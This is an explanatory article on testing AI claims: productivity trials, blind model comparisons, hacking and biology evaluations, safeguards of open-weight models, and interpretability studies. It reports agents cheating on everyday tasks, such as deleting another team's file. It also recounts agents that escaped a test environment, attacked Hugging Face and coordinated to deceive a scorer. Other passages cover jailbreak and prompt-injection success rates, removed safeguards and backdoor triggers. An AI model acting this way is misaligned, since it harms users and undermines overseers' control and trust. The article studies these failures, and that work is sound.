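These newer figures are probably too low. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and the work that AI was likely to speed up most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

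People report much larger gains when asked directly. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR warns that such answers may be inflated, since the programmers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

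Giving everyone AI is one way to keep participants from refusing to work without it. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. This shows progress between the two models, but not how working with either compares with working without AI.

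METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses evidence from inside the company to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it.

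### What one striking answer proves

In Bean's trial, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. If both had then told friends about the chatbot, they would have disagreed about whether it was dangerous or saved lives.

A single good or bad answer is possible at almost any level of reliability. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time will still succeed on the first try for about one person in 20. People also tend to share the answers that surprise them. If 10,000 people ask a question that a model gets wrong 1% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer they could post online.

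One success proves that a model can do a task, provided somebody has checked the answer and made sure that the model did not copy it or get it from the user's hints. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. But testing a claim about what a model usually does requires counting how often it does it.

An AI agent may be able to do a kind of work without doing it reliably. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer agents also had better scaffolds. So Claude Fable 5 can do some of this work to a professional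 standard, but it fell short on about five projects in six.

### How to run a small blind test

Someone who wants to know how well a model does a particular job can count how often it succeeds at tasks from that job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own benchmark index. Another Epoch AI researcher tested agents on three tasks, mostly from the researcher's own job, and argued that people should do much more of this testing, even though the marking is partly subjective.

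A test like this needs patience but no programming.

1. Write the tasks and the pass marks before seeing any answers. Otherwise it is tempting to lower the standard for an answer that reads well. If possible, have a second person agree on what counts as a pass, as Bean's doctors did.
2. Use material that isn't online, so that the model can't have memorised it or look it up. Old work with the names and details changed is suitable, but remove anything confidential before typing it into a company's app.
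3. Give every model the same instructions and tools, and start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Have somebody else collect the answers, remove the models' names and any distinctive formatting, and shuffle them. After marking, guess which model wrote each one. If most of the guesses are right, the names weren't really hidden.
5. Repeat each task at least three times.
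6. Count every failure, including refusals and unfinished answers. Don't give a model another attempt because it "nearly had it".
7. Write down the date, the exact name and version of each model, the app or host, the settings and the full instructions.

### An example with 20 tasks and two models

Suppose a housing charity wants a chatbot to read letters from landlords and explain what the tenant has to do. Its staff write 20 test letters based on old cases. An answer passes if it gives the right deadline and the right sum and doesn't invent any obligations. Model A is a closed model that the charity would pay for, and Model B is a small open-weight model that runs on the charity's own computer. Each model answers each letter three times, which makes 120 answers to mark, or about four hours at two minutes each. The staff decide in advance that a model passes on a letter if at least two of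 its three answers pass.

| Result on each letter | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers pass | 12 | 6 |
| Two pass | 3 | 5 |
| One passes | 2 | 4 |
| None pass | 3 | 5 |
| Letters passed | 15 | 11 |

To compare models A and B, the staff should look at the letters that only one model passed. Suppose that A alone passed six letters and B alone passed two, while both passed nine and both failed three. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time, so the charity can't conclude that A is better at such letters, even though it passed more of them. With 50 letters and the same proportions, the split would be 15 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 4% of the time.

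The repeats reduce the effect of luck. Model B gave mixed results on nine letters, so with only one answer per letter it could have scored anything from 6 to 15, and Model A anything from 12 to 17. A would very probably still have come out ahead, though its lead could easily have been two letters or six. But the repeats don't add new letters, so the standard error formula, applied to 20 letters, still gives A's 75% pass rate a margin of about 19 points either way.

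The charity can still decide which model to use. Even the better model gave at least one bad answer on 8 of the 20 letters, so staff would have to check every answer from either model. They may therefore prefer B, which is private and has no subscription fee. The five letters that B failed every time are also worth reading, because they may have something in common, such as two deadlines.

The test doesn't show which model is better in general, or how either would handle letters unlike these. It also doesn't show how well the chatbot would work for tenants, since staff wrote the instructions and supplied the whole letter. To find that out, the charity would have to watch real tenants use it and compare them with tenants who got help in the usual way.

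The staff could separately test whether AI would save them time by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, and timing every task. But METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its results were still consistent with anything from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, so a few dozen tasks would reveal only a very large effect.

### When open weights make the test repeatable

If the charity repeats the test next year, the company behind Model A may have changed it without changing its name. Model B will be the same as long as the staff keep the downloaded files, the software that runs them and a note of the settings. They can give it the same 20 letters and expect similar results, apart from random variation in sampling, or compare newer models against it. The old letters may not be a fair test of newer models, though, because the charity also sent them to the company behind Model A, which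 might train on them. Letters that the staff give only to Model B stay in the building, so that company can't train on them.

This advantage shrinks if a hosting company runs Model B for the charity. If the staff had to compress the model to fit their computer, the results apply only to the compressed copy.

Open weights also help with trials that have human participants. Researchers could repeat Bean's experiment with new participants, using both the same version of Llama 3 and a current model, to find out whether users have started to benefit. They can repeat it with GPT-4o only while OpenAI offers the version he tested.

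## How claims about danger and safety are tested

In Bean's medical trial, chatbots that could identify an illness by themselves did not make their users any better at identifying it. Similarly, a model may be able to do a dangerous task without helping anyone else to do it. Headlines often merge four claims that each need different evidence: that a model can do a dangerous task, that it helps people do it, that its safeguards hold, and that it behaves well when nobody asks it for anything harmful.

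| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a dangerous task | Attempts at the task itself, with good tools and with refusals out of the way | High scores on exam questions, or a refusal |
| Uplift: it helps people who could not do the task alone | A randomised trial of people with and without the model | A success by the model working alone |
| Safeguards: they stop people from misusing it | Determined attempts to get past them, and for open weights to remove them | Refusals of blunt requests |
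| Conduct: it behaves well unprompted | Ordinary tasks that leave room to cheat or overstep, with a record of every action | The model's description of how it would behave |

Moonshot AI's claim that it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro is about capability. To check it, outsiders would have to give the downloaded model hacking tasks. If the model refused to help with a crime, they would learn about its safeguards instead.

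### Whether a model can carry out an attack

Britain and the United States tested the hacking skills of the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot AI had released its weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 abilities it demonstrates, from triggering the flaw to running any code, which would let an attacker take over the target.

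Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 reached the most severe outcome on none of the 41 flaws, so its score does not mean that it can break into Chrome one time in three. The most capable models reached that outcome on an average of 20 flaws.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/41, or 7%. That is too far below 20 in 41 for chance to explain the difference. But the 7% limit applies only to flaws like these. They are all in one program, and other software may be easier to attack. Someone with better tools might also succeed more often with the same model.

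The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi's success rate is 2% to 40% (Wilson method), and it applies only to this network.

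UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Their simulated network was probably easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path to the end.

For these tests, the evaluators switched off the filters around the American models, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could get from each one. Kimi's safeguards were still on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

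### Whether a model helps a novice

Kimi's success came from a model working by itself under instructions from experts. To find out whether a model helps novices, researchers have to give it to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

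A trial that compares people with and without a model is much better evidence about uplift than the model's score on biology questions, but it can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real one. Suppose 153 people are split about evenly between the two groups, and 10% of those without the model complete the tasks. About 22% of those with the model would have to complete them for the difference to be statistically significant. If the model doubled people's chances from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would miss the effect more often than not.

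A larger trial would have reduced the effect of chance, but it would still have tested mid-2025 models. The best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly two to eight months, so by early 2026 people could probably download models about as good as those of mid-2025. Those available in December 2026 were better still, so a null result for the older models sets no upper limit on how much the newer ones help.

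The trial included only novices, so it also can't test claims about people who already have some training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, cites one such claim, a UK-led expert report's warning that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

### What a refusal is worth

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with hacking, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require it to build attacks but don't mention a crime. Criminals have no reason to state their purpose, so the second result is better evidence of how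 well the safeguards would work against them. However, a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

CAISI also asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results are not evidence that GLM-5.2 has more knowledge of dangerous biology than the American models, or that its answers would help anyone in a laboratory.

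Safeguards that usually hold may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

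1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Someone who made ten attempts would therefore succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 47% of the time against Neon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar figure from other tests, in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts.

Attempts are seldom independent, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test that gives an idea of how much this matters. Arena, the company that runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents on machines without internet access, and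 had other models judge whether the agents helped.

| | Share of runs in which the model complied | Share of requests with at least one compliance in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant | 44.2% | 68.3% |

For MiniMax's model, the formula would turn 44.2% into 95%, well above the 68.3% that Arena observed. The formula may also overstate the figures for Astra and Neon after ten attempts, unless attackers learn from each failure. The second column is higher because each request had five chances. 凤凰网 describes this increase over five runs as the model giving in when people keep asking, but Arena's test had no human follow-up.

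Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A tester who read only the final reply would have counted those cases as safe.

### Why open weights need a harder test

These tests all try to get a model to misbehave by giving it prompts. People who have downloaded the weights can also change the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why this makes the safeguards of closed models a poor guide:

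- Whoever runs the model can leave out any filters.
- With enough further training, people can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective methods can only make this more laborious.
- No company sees all the requests, so nobody can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible.
- Developers can't take a release back. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

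Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models whose safeguards people have removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Someone who wants such a model can download one without knowing how to make it.

It is difficult to compare the strength of open and closed safeguards by what it costs to break them, because one person may pay to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and everyone else can then download the result for free. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, which shows that closed models can have weak safeguards too.

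CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. It did not test any version of the model with its trained refusals removed.

A developer can go further by assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards and testing what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the company delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and measured how capable it became. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and published the weights.

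A test like this is far more informative than a count of refusals, but "worst case" means only the worst that the testers managed to produce. Others may have better data, more money or methods discovered since. Petropoulos and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged the model by its own framework, without external oversight. Other researchers can run their own tests on the public weights, but only after the release, so a bad result can't prevent it.

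Few developers test their open models as thoroughly as the risks require, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND. The paper sets four criteria for evaluations that take account of the particular risks of open weights, and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. Casper is an author of both this paper and the earlier one, so they are not independent calls for stricter tests. Some developers may have run tests they did not publish, but the public can't rely on those.

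Governments test some of the models that developers do not. In July 2026, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But in August, MacCarthy (2026) pointed out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's new voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer could also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. If they filter out documents containing dangerous knowledge before pretraining, someone who later trains away the model's refusals will have less of it to use.

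Casper and colleagues review research on data filtering and report mixed results. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, and that the filtered models were harder to retrain for harm. But another found that one version of the method was ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field. It seems not to give lasting protection when developers remove only a narrow scientific topic or try to change a general tendency such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues warn that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered.

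O'Brien, who also co-wrote the review, developed a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents too. Losing such documents would matter more in a subject like computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need stricter filtering.

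Filtering the training data can't protect against everything, because a user can put a missing document into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. The model may also be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains. Even if a developer says it filtered the data, someone still has to test what the finished model can do, including after further training.

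### Whether low scores come from the model or from missing filters

Open-weight models often do worse than closed ones on tests of safeguards. Part of the reason may be that the testers compared a model on its own with a product built around a model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Artificial Analysis ran the open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, but used the closed ones through their makers' services.

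Artificial Analysis chose this setup to imitate how a motivated person would approach each model. It is a sensible way to compare how easily people could misuse the models, and if anything it understates the risk from open-weight ones, because a motivated person could also retrain them. But a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils can't tell from the index which product would be safer, because the school could add its own filters to an open-weight model. Testers would have to run the same model with and without filters to separate the effect of training from that of filters.

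CAISI's comparison of safeguards has the same limitation. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It acknowledges that the developer's own service might have given different results.

A product's score can also depend on what it displays. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found Claude safer. Part of the gap came from the open-weight models' written reasoning, which sometimes contained a secret or forbidden content even though the final answer was a proper refusal. This is a real leak if users can read the reasoning. But a developer that hides the reasoning will do better on such a test, even if its model writes the same things.

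Filters are a less likely explanation when open-weight models behave badly on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which agents do everyday work and have a chance to cheat. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times.

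| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The best closed models did much better than any open-weight model, but the two worst models were also closed. These differences probably come mostly from training, since a filter that blocks questions about weapons would hardly affect how an agent frees up storage. Even models from the same company can differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as the worst Gemini 4 model, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Arena's test also suggests that training matters, because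 its models varied widely even though all had open weights. Compliance with harmful requests ranged from 3.6% of runs for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's model, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%.

The headline of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) adds that open models fared worst. That is false for the cheating test but closer to true for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Faisal reports that such attacks succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. But open-weight models also differ from one another in how well they resist prompt injection. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, although it resisted newly developed attacks less well than the American closed models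 did.

Gray Swan's exact ranking is uncertain because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Readers also can't check the test questions for faults, because Gray Swan keeps them private. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A cheating score from everyday tasks is also indirect evidence about danger. Cawley (2026) states the case for taking it seriously in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In a serious incident outside the tracker in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, while about 1,200 agents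 exchanged messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer. But nobody has shown how much more dangerous a model that cheats in 20% of runs is than one that cheats in 10%.

### Danger compared with what is already available

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss was that the model added little to the danger from models people could already use. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk:

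marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The second term is above zero because people already have search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight models. Suppose an attacker has an 8% chance of carrying out a certain attack with existing tools and a 9% chance with the new model. A report that the model "gives attackers a 9% chance" would be true, but the release would add only one percentage point. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding a new one protects almost nobody.

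Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models are released. If every developer may release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, eight releases could more than double the danger (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though every developer passed the test. Developers that don't run such a test also raise the baseline. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations, and the next developer could include those models in its baseline.

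The result also depends on which tools the developer counts as already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones. A closed model with the same abilities is usually less dangerous, because its maker can monitor how people use it and withdraw it, but the difference is smaller if someone can break its safeguards for under $300. Researchers make the same choice in uplift trials. They will probably find less uplift from the same new model if the control group can use last year's open-weight model than if it has only a search engine.

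Once the baseline has risen, one developer can't lower it by withholding a model, so the objection doesn't refute the argument about a single release. It is a stronger argument against using marginal risk as a rule for every developer, since together they set the baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues would prefer shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. A fixed threshold would not rise with each release, but somebody would have to test whether a new model crosses it, and results can come late. The trial with 153 novices appeared more than six months after the models it tested.

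## What weights reveal and what only the training data can show

People who have a model's weights can re-test its answers, read the probabilities of answers it did not give, change its internal activity while it runs, and train a copy further to see how it changes. To find out why training made the model work as it does, they usually need the training data too.

### Reading the answers a model did not give

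The ending of a drug's name often indicates what kind of drug it is. Names ending in "-cillin", such as ampicillin, belong to antibiotics. A model that defines ampicillin correctly may have learned about that drug, or it may only be going by the ending. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, told these apart by changing the name. They compared ampicillin with "dimicillin", which has an invented beginning and the real ending, and with "dimiglimto", which is invented throughout. For each name, they offered the model four answers and read the probability *p* it assigned to the definition of ampicillin's drug class. The share that comes from the ending alone is

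ending score = (*p*(dimicillin) − *p*(dimiglimto)) / (*p*(ampicillin) − *p*(dimiglimto))

If the three probabilities were 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto, the score would be 0.6/0.8, or 75%. A similar formula measures the effect of the beginning, and the rest depends on the whole name.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the name for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 157. For 250 others, it did not reliably treat the real name differently from an invented one. The model gave the right definition the highest probability about 93% of the time in each of the first two groups, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have distinguished them. The difference can matter in longer answers. For example, Ai2's Olmo 3, which relied on the ending of "antazoline", described how a different drug, naphazoline, works.

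The models' own explanations would not have revealed this. Mo's team asked three models to explain their answers on 70 drugs where they had relied on the ending, and at most three of each model's explanations mentioned it.

### Changing a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with each prompt. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

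The researchers first asked an earlier Olmo model to describe typical patients with multiple sclerosis. Women made up 94% of the patients it described, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the activations for "Male" at one middle layer, and inserted them while the model was processing the word "sclerosis". The inserted activations did not change the patients' gender at their original strength, but when the researchers doubled them, every patient became a man and the rest of the description stayed much the same. So the model handles a patient's gender largely in one place, which the researchers could control.

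They used this to look for bias in a more realistic task. After removing words that indicated gender from 1,000 hospital summaries, they inserted either "male" or "female" activations and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. It also answered yes 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones, though this difference varied a lot with the wording of the question. Race was harder to control than gender, and the model gave the intended race in only 76% to 79% of cases.

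Doubling activations might push a model into a state that no real prompt would cause. Ahsan's team therefore also put the patient's gender or race in the prompt, and found differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same directions. Anyone with a chat app could have run the second test, since the weights were needed only to find where in the model the information is.

### Training a copy further

Meditron3 is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further on medicine, so comparing the two shows what that training changed. When Mo's team asked questions such as whether a drug works for a certain condition, Meditron3 treated real drugs, invented drugs and nonsense words almost alike, as genuine medicines. It did not reliably distinguish 474 of 653 real drug names from nonsense, compared with 258 for Qwen2.5-7B. The extra medical training evidently made the model worse at recognising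 drugs that do not exist.

Researchers have more control if they train both copies themselves, as Spiesberger and colleagues did to measure how much reworded test questions raise scores. Two of their three models were Qwen models with undisclosed training data, but anything those models had already seen affected both copies equally. Each copy's scores still need checking, because part of Olmo's 11-point gap arose when the copy trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training.

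### What CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders with the weights sometimes find behaviour that the developer has not disclosed. The American security company CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and ran it without DeepSeek's filters, so any behaviour it found had to come from the weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) links flaws in the model's code to instructions that mentioned a subject that is sensitive in China.

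CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the opening instruction. The plain version told the model it was a coding assistant. Others added who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. None of the additions were related to the task. The company ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers per model, and had another AI model rate how secure the code was.

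With the plain instruction, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the difference is 8 percentage points. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported a bigger effect from CrowdStrike's tests, with nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. That group was also on CrowdStrike's list, but it is a poor example of Chinese political influence because developers everywhere train models not to help terrorists.

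The evidence on insecure code has several weaknesses:

- Each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers. Even if the additions had no effect, the worst of 120 versions could easily reach 24% or 25% by chance. CrowdStrike says that several results were statistically significant, but not how it tested them or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.
- A person checked only 85 of the AI judge's ratings, and the judge was right about 91% of the time. Its mistakes would matter if they were more common for code with political additions.
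- The company compared DeepSeek-R1 with two Western models on the plain instruction, but gave no figures for how secure their code was with the political additions.

gersonkroiz, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried to reproduce the effect without success. That attempt used a separate marking scheme for each task, and a commenter who examined the data concluded that about 85% of the code was insecure even without political words. If so, there was little room for those words to make it worse. The gap between 19% and 85% also suggests that the result depends heavily on what counts as insecure.

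A second finding is more convincing because it hardly depends on a judge. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often planned the task in detail, sometimes with some code, and then replied only that it could not help.

CrowdStrike does not know why the code became less secure. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write bad code. Training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have led it to associate these groups with negative behaviour in general. Checking that explanation would require DeepSeek's training data.

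### Why nobody can rule out a hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike notes that political bias was fairly easy to anticipate. A behaviour with an arbitrary trigger would be much harder to find. For example, someone could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain meaningless phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models are more exposed to backdoors because many developers often modify and redistribute them, and any of those developers could add harmful behaviour.

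Testers can't try every possible phrase. A model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, like Kimi K3, has about 10²⁶ possible five-token sequences, and trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take more than three billion years. Testing can still show that faults are rare in ordinary use. If a model makes no mistake on 30,000 typical prompts, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such prompts below about 1 in 10,000. But the model could still have a backdoor that works every time its trigger appears, if none of those prompts contained the trigger.

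Researchers also cannot read a model's weights as they would read a program, because the numbers have no labels. Activation patching helps them test a suspicion they already have. Ahsan's team could find where the model handled gender because they chose prompts that differed in gender. No equivalent procedure lists everything a model might do. Both patching studies also used models with about 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many.

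Inspecting the weights can show that a model has a particular hidden behaviour, but it can't currently prove that the model has none. Users of closed models are worse placed, because they have to look for hidden behaviour with even less access.

### Questions that need the training data

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting training data. A model's own answer about its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models may give a date that is too early, yet invent events dated long after it, and that several models seem to have more than one partial cutoff.

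Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to measure the cutoff using only a model's probabilities. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and calculated the model's perplexity on each version:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. If every probability were 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. The month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose version of Wikipedia the model fits best. For RedPajama, a model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, that month was in 2019.

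The researchers could detect this mismatch from the weights, but they needed the training data to find its cause. They searched RedPajama's published training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia pages were older versions. Recent collections of web pages contain many old copies, and the software meant to remove duplicates had missed them. A person who asks such a model about tax rules could therefore get answers that are years older than the stated cutoff.

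Published training data can also show whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, confirmed that every medical review it used was in Olmo's training data and that older reviews appeared more often.

A model's biases can contradict some of the data it was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared an older medical model's word probabilities with the hospital notes its developers had used. Of the statistically significant associations between patient groups and descriptive words, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in the notes. The bias may have come from the general text used to train the model before it saw any hospital notes, or from the training process. Researchers who couldn't check the notes would probably have assumed the bias came from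 them.

Even the training data does not always show what caused a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers still have no general theory of which abilities will emerge from which data. Versions of a model saved during training help to narrow the possibilities. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which studies where models' statements about themselves come from, found that one such behaviour did not increase while Olmo 2 was trained on four trillion tokens of text that was supposed to teach it. This suggests that the behaviour came from later training, although the researchers searched only an approximation of Olmo 2's training data.

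### Did these studies need fully open models?

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes several studies that outsiders did with Olmo models and says that in all of them "a fully open model was essential". The descriptions match four papers, and the claim is only partly true of them.

| Study | What weights were enough for | What needed training data or intermediate versions |
|---|---|---|
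| Ahsan and colleagues | Finding and changing how the model handles gender and race | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues (*Dated Data*) | Measuring the real cutoff | Explaining why it differs from the stated one |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Training copies on reworded test questions | Finding test questions in Olmo's data |
| Mo and colleagues | Measuring reliance on the endings of drug names, and locating it in the model | Relating it to how often each name occurs in the data, and to stages of training |

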